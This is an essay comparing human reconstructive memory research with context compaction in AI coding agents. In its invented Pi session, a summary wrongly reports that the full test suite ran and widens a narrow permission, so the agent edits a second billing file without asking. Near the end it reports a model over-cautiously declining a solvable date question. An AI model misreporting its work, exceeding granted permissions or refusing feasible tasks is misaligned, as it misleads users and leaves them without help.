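# Adaptive constructive memory and the case that lossy compaction is functional

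## Constructive memory in people and compaction in AI agents

Constructive memory is the view in psychology that people rebuild a past event whenever they remember it, partly from what they retained and partly from what they know about similar events. AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. When the record of the work grows too long for the model to take in, the program performs compaction: it replaces most of the record with a shorter text, usually a summary, and the model continues from there. AI researchers used to regard human memory as a design to avoid. In 1989 the psychologists J. R. Anderson and Milson reported that whenever they talked with AI researchers about using human models as a guide, somebody would object to building in "something so unreliable as human memory".

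Daniel Schacter quoted the remark in *The Seven Sins of Memory* (1999) to disagree with it, arguing that memory's errors are by-products of processes that serve people well. AI agents that run for hours now depend on summaries of their own earlier work, which also lose detail and can include things that never happened. Whether Schacter's defence applies to these summaries depends partly on how similar the two processes are, and their errors are more alike than their mechanisms.

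### Remembering as reconstruction

In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described remembering as "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", built from a little surviving detail and a mass of organized past experience, or schemata. This broke with the view of memory as a storehouse, in which an experience leaves a trace and remembering retrieves it. Hirst (2022), in *Breaking from the Past*, writes that scholars have held that view since at least Plato. Hirst explains Bartlett's idea with the example of a tennis player, who draws on thousands of earlier strokes but makes a new one each time to fit the ball and the light.

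Psychologists now mostly use "schema" to mean organized general knowledge, such as what normally happens in a restaurant, that guides how people understand and remember new events. Bartlett meant something less fixed. In *The Constructive Mind*, Wagoner points out that Bartlett was trying to overcome the idea of a structure in the head that stores information.

The best-known evidence comes from a Native American folktale that Bartlett gave to Cambridge students. In *The War of the Ghosts*, two young men go to the river to hunt seals, hear war-cries in the fog and hide behind a log. Men in a canoe invite them to join a raid upriver. One refuses, saying that he has no arrows and that his relatives do not know where he is, but the other goes. During the fight, the young man hears a warrior say that "that Indian" has been hit. He realizes the warrior means him, but he feels nothing and concludes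 that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise, something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

Bartlett also printed one reader's version from 20 hours later. It has the men fishing and leaves out the fog and the log. The man who joins the raid now makes the complaint about arrows. The enemy have become the ghosts, and the wounded person is only "some one", so the hero's death no longer has a cause. The retelling still reads smoothly and keeps most of the gist (the general meaning of an experience, as opposed to its exact details). Someone who had only this version could not tell which parts had changed.

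Other students added details. Hirst reports that many set the tale on an island, and that the "something black" often became foam or vomit, which makes more sense to a Western reader. Bartlett's method was loose. He would stop students crossing the quad, days or years later, and ask what they remembered. For decades nobody managed to repeat the result in full. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, with tests after 15 minutes, a week and six months. People forgot more of the story as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still recalled.

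Reconstructed memories can be accurate, though textbooks often credit Bartlett with concluding that reconstruction means error. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, reread Bartlett's book and found several cases of precise recall, including a Swazi herdsman who could give the exact details of cattle deals. Bartlett's theory also covers these cases, because material that fits a person's schemas should survive largely intact, while material that fits badly but can still be absorbed gets changed. Ost and Costall read the experiments as showing that memory is more schematic than people admit, which is a much weaker claim than that it is always unreliable.

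Episodic memory is memory for events tied to a time and place, such as reading that folktale or eating a particular dinner in Lisbon. Semantic memory is general knowledge of facts and concepts, such as the fact that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. People can use this knowledge without recalling when they learned it. Endel Tulving made both terms standard in 1972, although he later called the distinction "not at all original" in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Tulving, 1987). The two kinds of memory constantly work together. The reader who turned seal hunting into fishing presumably used semantic knowledge of what people usually do at rivers to fill a gap in an episodic memory.

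### False memories from a word list

One could blame the oddity of the folktale for the errors. A much plainer procedure produces them too. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived an experiment that James Deese had published in 1959, and psychologists now call it the Deese/Roediger-McDermott task, or DRM task. An experimenter reads out a list of words that all relate to one word missing from the list. For example:

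*table, sit, legs, seat, soft, desk, arm, sofa, wood, cushion, rest, stool*

The missing word is *chair*. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six such lists, at about a word every second and a half. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, but also wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. It tended to appear in the last fifth of what they wrote.

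On a recognition test, participants accepted 86% of the words they had heard and 84% of the missing ones, but only 2% of unrelated new words. They said they were sure they had heard more than half of the missing words. These six lists were among those in Deese's set that produced the most false recall, but participants in a second experiment with 24 longer lists still recalled the missing words 55% of the time.

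Schacter favors the explanation that people store the gist of the list, and that *chair* matches the gist as well as *sofa* does. Schacter cites a supporting study in which false recognition fell when each word came with a picture, apparently because people then expected to remember a picture and rejected words that brought none to mind. Deese's own finding points to simple association, which need not involve gist. The more readily the listed words made people think of the missing word, the more often people falsely recalled it, with a correlation of .87. The two explanations are hard to distinguish with these lists, and Schacter acknowledges that the gist explanation has rivals.

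### How compaction works

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each request must contain everything the model should use. The harness, the program around the model that runs its tools and stores its files, therefore resends the whole conversation every time. The context window limits how long each request can be.

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes this loop in Pi, the company's coding agent. The first request contains a system prompt with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the user's message. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to open a file. Pi runs the call and sends a second request with everything so far plus the file's contents. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. Each step lengthens the trajectory, the full record of messages, actions and results. Once the record exceeds the context window,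 the request fails. Earendil adds that a model's output gets worse as its context grows, which is a reason to shorten the history even earlier.

The user could simply open a new conversation and lose every decision made so far. Compaction is the alternative.

Pi starts compaction when the space left in the context window falls below a reserve, which is 16,384 tokens by default according to Pi's *Compaction Reference* (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with a 200,000-token window therefore reaches the trigger at 183,616 tokens. Other harnesses set the trigger as a fraction of the window. Docker's agent software defaults to 90%, as does Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, according to Inspect's *Compaction* documentation.

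Pi then counts backwards from the newest message until it has about 20,000 tokens, roughly 5 to 20 turns, and keeps those word for word. It turns everything older into a plain transcript. The first losses occur at this step, before any summarizing, because Pi cuts each tool result to 2,000 characters and leaves out the model's reasoning.

A model called the summarizer writes the compacted text from the transcript. It can be the model that was doing the task or a different one, and Docker's documentation mentions using a cheaper and faster model. Pi's prompt describes the summarizer as "a context summarization assistant" and asks for fixed sections: the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps, and any data needed to continue. Pi adds lists of the files the agent has read and changed, taken directly from the tool calls. Earendil compares the ideal result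 to the briefing that one shift gives the next.

The next request consists of the system prompt, the tools, the summary, and the recent messages that Pi set aside. The model continues from these, without the older messages.

A long session is compacted several times. At the second compaction, the summarizer receives the first summary and the newer messages, but not the messages that the first summary replaced. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) studied a similar process in people. It compared one person repeatedly recalling a DRM list with a chain of people, each passing on what they recalled to the next. Recall of the real words held steady for a single person but fell markedly along the chain. The false words stayed at the same level along the chain, so they made up a growing share of what people passed on. An agent's summarizer is like someone far down the chain when it summarizes the oldest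 part of a session. The experiment doesn't show whether language models drift in the same way, but it is a reason to check.

### What compaction leaves recoverable

Three other techniques also deal with an agent's past, and they differ from compaction in what the agent can get back.

Some harnesses remove bulky tool results without summarizing anything. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, writes any result above about 80,000 characters to a file and leaves the beginning, the end and a pointer in the conversation. The agent can open the file if it needs the rest. Deleting old results without keeping a copy is riskier because, although the agent can reread a source file, it can't recover the output of a failure that happened only once.

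An agent can write what it expects to need in files, which remain even if the conversation is compacted or lost. Inspect combines these notes with compaction. When a memory tool is available, Inspect warns the model before compaction so that it can save material first, but anything the model does not save can still be lost.

Hirst describes how training a neural network on an experience adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, so that no single part of the network is the memory of that event. An engineer cannot read the event back from the weights, and if nobody has kept the training data, much of the event's detail cannot be recovered. Compaction changes only the text the model works from and leaves its weights the same, however many times it is repeated.

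Hirst considers such networks a good modern version of Bartlett's schemata. If that is right, the schema in compaction is whatever the summarizer learned in training about how coding sessions usually go, which is stored in its weights.

Compaction falls somewhere between these cases. Pi stops sending the old messages to the model but keeps them in the session file on disk, where a person, or an add-on that searches the history, can still find them. The agent loses the information unless it has a way to search the old record and a reason to do so, and a summary that seems complete gives it no reason to search.

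### A coding session before and after

In an invented Pi session, a user asks the agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. After several hours, the history is long enough to trigger compaction. The table compares some of the older material with how a summary might plausibly represent it.

| In the history | In the summary | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the double charges stopped | "Goal: stop duplicate charges at checkout" | Kept |
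| The user forbids changes to the live database | "Do not modify the live database" | Kept |
| The user allows edits to one billing file, `retry.py`, and wants the agent to ask before touching the others | "User approved edits to billing code" | Widened |
| The agent tries locking each order during payment; the program freezes in 2 of 40 trials, so the agent drops the idea | "Rejected locking: unreliable" | Shortened |
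| The agent labels each charge so that the payment company ignores repeats, then runs only the checkout tests | "Added charge labels; ran full test suite" | Partly false |
| Two tests fail, and the agent guesses that time zones are to blame | "Two tests fail because of time zones" | Guess turned into fact |
| A 60,000-character log shows, near its end, that double charges follow a 30-second timeout | Nothing | Dropped |

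Compaction could not have preserved the log entry, because Pi passed on only the first 2,000 characters of the log and the agent had mentioned the timeout only in its reasoning, which Pi leaves out. The "full test suite" is closer to the missing word in a DRM list, because a session like this one normally includes it.

Much of the compaction goes well. The agent now works from perhaps 22,000 tokens instead of 184,000, still has its goal, and will not waste another hour on locking. But it looks for a time-zone bug that does not exist, and along the way it edits a second billing file without asking. Nothing in its context forbids the edit. The lost rule was a side constraint, a standing instruction that governs how to do a task without changing the goal, and researchers have measured how often real summaries drop such instructions. The rule would have survived word for word if the user had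 put it in `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that Pi loads into every request. The agent can reopen the log if something makes it doubt the time-zone theory, but the exact terms of the permission now exist only in the session file and the user's memory.

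## Schacter's argument that memory errors are by-products of useful processes

Schacter argues that human memory errors come from processes people would be worse off without. He set out the argument in the 1999 article and developed it in a book with the same title, *The Seven Sins of Memory* (2001). People make the same sort of mistake as a summary that reports a full test suite when the agent ran only the checkout tests, which looks like a program fault.

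The seven sins are transience (forgetting over time), absent-mindedness (lapses of attention), blocking (failing to retrieve something that is still stored), misattribution (assigning a memory to the wrong source), suggestibility (taking on memories that other people suggest), bias (letting present beliefs and feelings colour the past) and persistence (remembering what one would rather forget). In outline, the argument about them goes like this:

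1. People rarely need every detail of an experience, and a memory that kept them all would be cluttered.
2. Human memory copes by keeping few details about sources, relying on gist and using schemas.
3. Each of these features is useful.
4. Each of them sometimes makes people remember things wrongly.
5. The errors therefore come from the same processes as the benefits.
6. So the errors are by-products of useful processes, and they do not show that memory is badly designed.

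Schacter supports the first premise with the case of Shereshevski, a Russian mnemonist who remembered almost everything that happened to him and could not think in abstract terms. Schacter also cites John Anderson's evidence that people tend to forget what they are unlikely to need.

Memory errors could be by-products of useful processes and still be flaws. Exhaust fumes are a by-product of a useful engine, and engineers still treat them as a problem. To show that the errors are not flaws, Schacter would also have to show that no other design could keep the benefits with fewer errors. The article and the book mostly assume this by describing the errors as the downside of a trade-off.

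### Sources, gist and schemas

People often remember a fact without remembering who told them, or a face without remembering where they saw it. Schacter thinks human memory records such details only when something signals that they will matter, as a well-adapted memory might. This can cause errors when someone later needs a source that wasn't recorded. For example, a witness may correctly find a suspect's face familiar but wrongly remember seeing it at the crime. Mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in more than 75% of the first 250 cases in which DNA evidence cleared a convicted person, according to Schacter's *Memory* (2013).

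If Schacter is right, people form false memories in the DRM task because they rely on gist. Relying on gist also helps people form categories. To learn what a bird is, a child has to notice what cardinals and orioles share and ignore how different they look. James McClelland built a computer model of memory that generalizes in this way, and observed that such generalization "gives rise to distortions as an inherent by-product".

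Schemas help people predict what comes next, but they can also lead people to remember things that never happened, as Bartlett's readers did. Schacter describes a 1980 experiment by Spiro in which people read about Bob, who wants to marry Margie but does not want children. In one version, Margie is horrified because she badly wants them. Some readers then learned that the two had married anyway. When they recalled the story later, they added incidents that made sense of the ending, and one remembered the couple agreeing to adopt. Readers whose ending fitted the story made no such errors.

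If these errors depend on useful processes, people who lack the processes should make fewer of them. Schacter's laboratory found that patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus and surrounding tissue were less likely than healthy people to accept the related word missing from the list, though they also recognized fewer of the words they had studied. David Beversdorf and colleagues found that autistic adults recognized as many studied words as other people but wrongly accepted fewer related ones. Schacter concludes that the autistic adults had kept the individual words without the gist, and that false recognition is partly a by-product of the ability to generalize.

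The amnesia result is good evidence that this error requires a memory that otherwise works. The autism result is weaker evidence than it looks. The autistic group did better on the test, and Schacter infers from their fewer errors that they generalized less. That inference assumes the link between generalizing and error that his argument is supposed to establish.

People can also make gist errors when the detail is still in memory. In *Memory distortion*, Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques (2011) describe an experiment in which people saw three pictures at a time and had to pick the one they had studied or reject all three. They often accepted a picture that only resembled a studied one, but when the studied picture appeared next to it, they overwhelmingly chose correctly. They had stored the detail and failed to retrieve it, so the need to save space cannot fully explain their errors.

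### Adaptations, exaptations and spandrels

Schacter borrows three terms from biology to discuss how evolution relates to memory errors that are by-products. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection produced because it helped its bearers reproduce. An exaptation is a useful feature that selection did not produce for its present role. Feathers, for example, probably kept birds warm before birds used them to fly, and reading is too recent for selection to have produced it. A spandrel is an exaptation that began as a side effect. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took the word from architecture, where it means the space between structural parts such as arches. Artists painted evangelists in the spandrels of San Marco in Venice, though nobody had built the spaces for that purpose.

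In the 2001 book, persistence and transience are the most likely adaptations. An animal that cannot forget a predator has a better chance of avoiding the next one, and the rate of forgetting may match how quickly information stops being used. Schacter classes absent-mindedness, blocking, misattribution and suggestibility as probable spandrels, partly because it is hard to see why selection would favour remembering events that never happened. He treats bias as an incidental result of using general knowledge to remember, and its form probably varies between cultures. In *On the evolution of a functional approach to memory*, Schacter (2021) still described persistence and transience as adaptations and the other five errors as exaptations or spandrels.

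Schacter suggested in 1999 that some of the sins are "spandrels gone awry", because a false memory can put an innocent person in prison, whereas the spandrels of San Marco do the building no harm. The label fits badly. Gould counted spandrels as exaptations because they had acquired a use, and nobody has found a use for a witness's false memory of a face. Schacter's argument requires only the ordinary idea of a side effect.

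Schacter's *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory* (2012) makes the argument without any claim about evolution. It defines an adaptive constructive process as one that plays a functional role in memory or thought and produces errors as a consequence. "Adaptive" here means only that the process is beneficial. This leaves open how memory came to be this way, which the data could not settle, according to the 2011 review. Psychologists can test this narrower claim in a laboratory. Because the definition does not require the process to have evolved, it could also apply to one that engineers built, although what counts as a function there is a further question.

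### Remembering and imagining

Generalization is one benefit that might justify the errors. In 2007 Schacter and Donna Addis proposed another, the ability to imagine the future. Under their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, people imagine future events by recombining pieces of remembered episodes. Someone planning a dinner might picture a new colleague from one memory at the table from another and guess how the conversation will go. The future rarely repeats the past exactly, so a memory system that can recombine parts of episodes is more useful for planning than one that can only replay whole episodes. The same flexibility also means that people sometimes put the pieces together wrongly when they are trying to remember.

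Brain scans show that remembering past events and imagining future ones activate much the same network, which includes the hippocampus and parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Several patients with amnesia have trouble imagining the future as well as recalling the past, and the two abilities also decline together in old age and Alzheimer's disease.

People can confuse imagined events with remembered ones. In imagination inflation, imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened. Mazzoni and Memon asked participants in the UK to imagine a nurse removing a skin sample from their little finger, a procedure that nobody performs there. About 30% of them developed a false memory of it, roughly four times the rate among people who had only read about it.

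These findings are strong evidence that remembering and imagining share mechanisms, but weaker evidence that memory is constructive because people need to imagine, since both abilities could depend on something more basic. In *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) point out that the hypothesis does not explain why patients with hippocampal damage also navigate poorly. According to the 2026 review *Time in mind*, specialized parts of the network respond to the content of an event rather than strictly to whether it lies in the future. Imagination inflation also has a second explanation. Schacter accepts that it happens largely because people lose track of where a mental image came from, which is the problem of sparse source memory again.

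An awkward objection to this idea is that people are often bad at imagining the future. They misjudge how happy events will make them and underestimate how long tasks will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. Imagining an outcome can even change a forecast without any new evidence. Before the 1976 US election, people who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning became more likely to predict that candidate's victory.

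Schacter replies that imagined futures mislead when they leave out something important and help when they include it. An experiment by Shelley Taylor and colleagues makes this near-truism more specific. Students who imagined the steps of studying for an exam started earlier, studied longer and got higher grades than students who imagined how good a high grade would feel. In another experiment, people who imagined spending money in a pub on a future date became more willing to wait for a larger sum, such as $70 in 90 days instead of $50 immediately. Similarly, a compaction summary that states the goal clearly is little use if the next step depends on a timeout that the summary left out.

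The planning fallacy remains a problem for Schacter because the memory error harms planning, the benefit that is supposed to make such errors worthwhile. People tend to predict how long a task will take from memories of earlier tasks, and they sometimes remember those tasks as shorter than they were. A person who remembers last year's tax return as an hour's work, when it took all afternoon, will set aside too little time this year. Schacter rightly cites this as a sign of how closely memory and imagination are connected.

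### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Writers who call memory errors adaptive can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Applied to the missing word *chair* | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Errors are by-products of a useful process | Storing the gist of the list is useful, and it also makes people recall *chair* | Engaging the process brings the benefit and increases the error |
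| **B.** The erroneous content is itself useful | Wrongly recalling *chair* helps the person | People do better because of the false memory than they would without it |
| **C.** Accuracy is not memory's function, so misremembering is no malfunction | Memory did its job, although *chair* was not on the list | An account of what memory is for, and reasons to prefer it to accuracy |

Schacter mostly argues that memory errors are by-products of useful processes, but sometimes words this as if the errors themselves were adaptive. In 2013, for example, Schacter wrote that false recognition errors can be "viewed as adaptive because they reflect retention of useful information". The useful information is the gist that the person retained, and the error is only a sign that they retained it.

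Schechtman (2026) goes further in *Defending the narrative self*, drawing on Schacter to defend the idea that people constitute themselves by narrating their lives. Schechtman writes that the seven sins "serve an adaptive purpose", which is claim B, but bases this on research offered in support of claim A. Schechtman's next paragraph moves towards claim C, concluding that perfect fidelity is not always the ideal. All three claims may be true, but evidence for claim A does not establish B or C.

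### Testing whether errors are by-products

Schacter and colleagues acknowledge that people with low intelligence, frontal lobe damage or symptoms of post-traumatic stress tend to have more distorted memories. One might expect the opposite if distortion came from a useful process. In response, they cite the amnesic patients, and brain scans in which accurate recognition and gist-based false recognition activate many of the same regions. In one such study, the overlap disappeared when people mistakenly said they had seen shapes unlike anything they had studied.

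This does not explain the correlations, but they are compatible with claim A. The number of errors people make depends on how much gist they store and how well they check what comes to mind, so poor checking would let through more errors from the same useful process. The correlations are evidence against treating a high error rate as a sign of a good memory.

A more general worry is that by-product stories are easy to invent, because a writer can find some benefit to pair with any error. Gould criticized "just so" stories in evolutionary psychology that explained traits as adaptations. By-products are if anything easier to propose, since they need no function of their own. Schacter agreed in 2001 that such hypotheses needed tests, and knew of no direct evidence about the origins of the sins. In a 2021 update, he conceded that the adaptive view had little experimental support in 2001.

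Some later experiments test the connection directly. Carpenter and Schacter (2017) showed people a man holding a toy in a living room with a white couch and, separately, a boy holding the same toy in a room with a brown couch. The next day, participants had to work out that the man and the boy were connected, and to recall the details of each scene. They were more likely to place the man in the room with the brown couch when they made the correct inference than when they made an incorrect one, but only if they were asked about the rooms after the inference. The pattern held across four experiments. If the people who made correct inferences had mixed up the scenes from the start, they would have made the same mistakes when asked before the inference. It seems that joining the two scenes to make the inference led people to confuse them.

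Thinking about the future also produces memory errors. Dewhurst and colleagues (2016) had people imagine a future holiday and rate how relevant each word on a DRM list was to planning it. These participants falsely recalled more related words that were not on the list than people who related the list to a past event or rated how pleasant the words were. They did not recall more of the words that were on the list, so the experiment shows the errors but not a benefit.

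Thakral and colleagues (2019) came closer to showing both. They had people practice recalling specific details of a video. In other experiments, this practice had made imagined futures richer and improved problem solving. Here it also increased false recall of DRM words. That increase follows from claim A if the practice strengthens recombination. If false recall came only from gist, attention to detail should have reduced it.

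The best causal evidence comes from mice. Neurons that store one event stay unusually excitable for about six hours, so a second event in that period recruits some of the same cells, which may help link related memories. Lau and colleagues (2020) taught mice to fear one tone and then exposed them to a harmless one. The mice came to fear the harmless tone if they heard it three hours later, but not 24 hours later. Silencing the relevant neurons at three hours reduced the false fear, and activating them at 24 hours increased it. It is less certain how the linking benefits the mouse.

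Claim A is now well supported for misattribution, the sin for which Schacter also finds the evidence especially strong. But none of these experiments shows that the benefit requires the error.

### When the false content helps

The best case for claim B comes from bias. People tend to remember their grades as better than they were, and Taylor has argued that mildly flattering illusions of this kind support mental health. Depressed people tend to lack them. If Taylor is right, the false content itself helps, because an accurate memory of the grades would not have the same effect. McKay and Dennett reviewed the false beliefs that normally functioning minds produce and accepted only positive illusions as adaptations in the strict evolutionary sense. Even this benefit may not hold in every culture, since Steven Heine and colleagues have gathered evidence that Japanese people tend to view themselves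 critically. For DRM errors, the case for claim B rests mainly on experiments in which a falsely recalled word later helps people solve a puzzle.

### Accuracy and the function of memory

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard defends claim C. In *Is memory for remembering?* (2014), he argues that remembering is one operation of a larger system. This system recombines pieces of experience into past events that might or might not have occurred, to help simulate possible future ones. On his view, many ordinary cases of misremembering are normal results of this system, not malfunctions.

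Claim A already supports part of this conclusion. A smoke alarm sensitive enough to catch a small fire will also go off when someone burns toast. The alarm is still working normally, its function is still to detect fires, and its accuracy still matters. Memory could likewise make errors while working normally and still have the function of getting the past right.

Showing that accuracy is not one of memory's functions would require a further argument, which descriptions of the simulation hypothesis sometimes omit. In 2011 Schacter and colleagues called preparing for the future "a primary function" of episodic memory. *Time in mind* describes the same hypothesis as holding that "the primary function" is to supply details for recombination, as opposed to keeping a faithful record. If memory has several functions, accuracy can be one of them. Planning itself depends on accuracy, because a person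 who misremembers which road floods will plan the wrong route.

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, accepts much of De Brigard's account but still gives accuracy a role. Michaelian's simulation theory treats remembering as a way of imagining one's own past, and allows people to remember an event successfully without retaining any information from it. The philosopher Robins objects that the theory ignores an important difference. People recall *chair* because they retained something from hearing *table* and *sofa*, but when experimenters persuade people that they once got lost in a shopping mall, those people have retained nothing from the event, since it never happened.

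Michaelian distinguishes DRM errors from confabulation by whether the process behind them is reliable, meaning that it usually gives accurate results. A DRM error is an occasional mistake by a reliable process. Confabulation comes from an unreliable one, even if the result happens to be true, as it would be if one of the participants really had got lost in a mall. On this view, an occasional error is not a malfunction, but a process has to be right most of the time to count as remembering.

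Munro (2020), in *Remembering the Past and Imagining the Actual*, rejects the assumption that remembering is the same kind of process as imagining future or hypothetical events, because they differ in what they let a person know. Remembering that you locked the door gives you a reason to believe it is locked, which merely imagining it does not. This difference remains despite the overlap in brain scans, and it is a good reason to doubt the stronger forms of claim C.

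Michaelian's account also requires the process to be internal to the person. Someone who reads a diary entry about a day they have forgotten may feel that they remember it, but they may only have relearned it, along with any mistakes in the diary. An agent that continues from a summary is much like this reader, because it has no memory of the session to check the summary against.

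## When forgetting helps: predicted need and overfitting

Schacter's argument starts from the premise that people rarely need every detail of an experience. Part of the evidence comes from John Anderson, who asked which memories a person should be able to recall easily, given that nobody can keep them all readily available at once. His approach, called rational analysis, works out the best solution to a problem people face and compares it with what they do. Some neuroscientists go further and argue that forgetting improves what people learn from experience. This is easier to test in AI agents, because researchers can delete part of an agent's history and see whether the agent performs better.

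### Need probability

Looking through memories costs effort, so it pays to start with the ones most likely to be useful and to stop at some point. Anderson's rule for stopping uses three quantities. The need probability, *p*, is the chance that a person needs a particular memory now. *G* is the gain from retrieving a memory that the person needs, and *C* is the cost of considering one. A memory is worth considering as long as

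*pG* > *C*

The need probability depends on how often and how recently the person has used the memory, and on the present situation. Bayes' rule combines these if one writes the probability as odds, meaning the chance that the person needs the memory divided by the chance that they don't:

*need odds* = *prior odds from past use* × *likelihood ratio of the present cues*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the cues are if the person needs the memory than if they don't. Suppose the odds that someone needs a former colleague's name on a given occasion are 1 to 50. They then walk into the colleague's old office, a cue that is 20 times more likely if they are about to need the name than if they aren't. The odds rise to 20 × 1/50 = 0.4, which is a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. If the benefit of retrieving the name is ten times the effort of considering it, the rule requires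 a probability above 0.1. The name was not worth considering before the cue, when the probability was about 0.02, but it is worth considering afterward.

On this account, a lot of forgetting is temporary. The name stayed in memory and became easy to retrieve when the cue arrived. Summarizing is harder because the choice of what to keep comes before the later cues. A log line about a 30-second timeout may look like noise at compaction but prove vital an hour later, when it is no longer in the context.

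The analysis usually treats *G* as the same for every memory, so only need probability affects the ranking. That is reasonable for names and word meanings. But an agent may need the rule against changing a live database only once in a hundred sessions, and forgetting it that once could be disastrous. Ranking by need probability alone would put the rule near the bottom, so theories of lossy memory also have to give weight to items that are rarely needed but harmful to forget.

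### Headlines, speech to children and email

If human memory follows need probability, people should find a memory harder to recall as they become less likely to need it. An earlier version of the theory used a mathematical model of library loans, and Herbert Simon objected that its predictions depended on the model's assumptions. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, therefore directly measured how often people need the same information again.

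They used three records: the words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days, the words people said to young children, and the senders of the emails Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. They counted each occurrence as a demand on someone's memory. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline, for example, has to recall who he is to decide whether to read the article. They then tested how well the pattern of use over 100 days, or 100 utterances for the speech, predicted use on the next day or in the next utterance.

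Past frequency almost perfectly predicted the chance that a word or email sender would appear next. A word that had appeared in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day. The chance was somewhat lower for email senders (0.9 times the past rate) and for words in speech to children (0.76 times), because new senders and new words kept appearing.

The odds also fell with the time since an item last appeared, quickly at first and then slowly. On the fitted curve for headlines, a word has about a 12% chance of appearing if it appeared the day before, under 3% if it last appeared ten days ago, and 0.5% after 100 days. The curve is a power function, so each doubling of the delay cuts the odds by the same fraction, about 40% for headlines. The exponents were similar in the three records, at 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email.

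Human forgetting also follows a power function. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them 20 minutes to 31 days later, and the effort he saved fell along such a curve as the delay grew. The spacing effect has a counterpart in the records too. People tested soon after studying remember more if they studied twice in quick succession, while people tested much later remember more if they spread the sessions out. Similarly, a word that appears twice in quick succession is more likely to return soon, but less likely to return after a long gap, than a word whose two appearances were further apart.

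The curves match in shape but not in steepness. Ebbinghaus's savings fell by only about 8% with each doubling of the delay. Anderson and Schooler expect such differences because their theory does not specify how need odds translate into a particular measure of memory, but this also makes the theory easier to satisfy. They believe memory has its form because the environment does, but concede that the resemblance could be accidental. Memory could also shape the environment, because the people who write headlines and emails rely on memories that already fade along such a curve.

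Applying the same statistics to an agent's history would be risky. A user typically states a standing instruction once, at the start of a session, so measures of frequency and recency make it look like one of the things the agent is least likely to need.

### Forgetting and overfitting

Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, argue that forgetting improves decisions as well as saving effort. In their view, the goal of memory is to make good decisions, and keeping information is useful only if it serves that goal. Forgetting reduces the influence of outdated information. It also prevents overfitting, which is learning the incidental details of particular cases so closely that performance on new cases suffers. Like Schacter, they cite the mnemonist Shereshevski as evidence.

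They also review evidence that animals have biological mechanisms for forgetting. Mice normally recognize an object one day after first seeing it, but not after three. When researchers reduced the activity of a protein called Rac1 in the hippocampus, the mice still recognized the object after five days. Increasing Rac1 activity made them forget within 24 hours. The experiment shows that forgetting is partly an active process, but it doesn't show that forgetting improved the mice's decisions.

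Statisticians explain overfitting by dividing the error of an estimate into bias and variance. Suppose one learned the estimate many times, each time from fresh experiences. Bias is how far the average of those estimates would be from the true value, and variance is how much the estimates would differ from one another. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

For example, suppose a bus journey takes 30 minutes on average. Trip times vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so the variance of one trip is 100. Later, roadworks add 20 minutes to every trip.

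| Roadworks? | Basis of the estimate | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | One trip | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| No | Average of four trips | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Yes | Average of four trips from before the roadworks | −20 | 25 | 425 |
| Yes | One trip during the roadworks | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A rider who bases the estimate on one vividly remembered trip will typically be off by about 10 minutes. Averaging four trips halves that to 5 minutes, because a slow driver on one day and a run of green lights on another partly cancel out. Once the roadworks start, the old average is off by about 20 minutes, and the rider would do better to forget it and rely on a single new trip. Deciding when to stop adding new experiences to an old average is a hard problem.

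However, the average is better because it uses four trips, not because the rider has forgotten them. A rider who remembered all four could calculate the same average and also check the dates to see when the trips got longer. Discarding the individual trips saves space but doesn't improve the estimate. The old average misleads only a rider who doesn't notice that conditions have changed.

In WGBH's *Could the best memory system be one that forgets* (2017), Richards describes overfitting as what happens when a machine stores too much information. But neural networks with ample capacity don't always overfit. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' finding that successful image-recognition networks could memorize entirely random labels. These networks had plenty of room to memorize their training data, yet they generalized well. *One system for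 learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) describes a single network with spare capacity that learned general rules and also remembered individual episodes. Forgetting may well protect a brain from overfitting, but these networks show that a system can generalize without forgetting.

An agent can't overfit to its context window in this strict sense, because reading text doesn't change the model's weights. But outdated or irrelevant text can still cause mistakes, so a shorter history might help for a related reason.

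### Longer inputs and worse answers

"Context rot" is agent builders' term for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) measured it in 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the design was sensible because the researchers held the task constant and changed only the amount of text around it.

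In one test, models had to say what writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The answer was a single sentence hidden among unrelated text. Models did worse as the text grew longer, and worse still when it also contained a similar but wrong answer, such as the best tip from a college *professor*. Four such wrong answers lowered performance more than one did.

The test closest to an agent's situation used 306 questions about long chat histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens. Every model did better when Chroma gave it only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300 tokens. Some of the failures were due to excessive caution. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, on the mistaken grounds that the history gave no dates.

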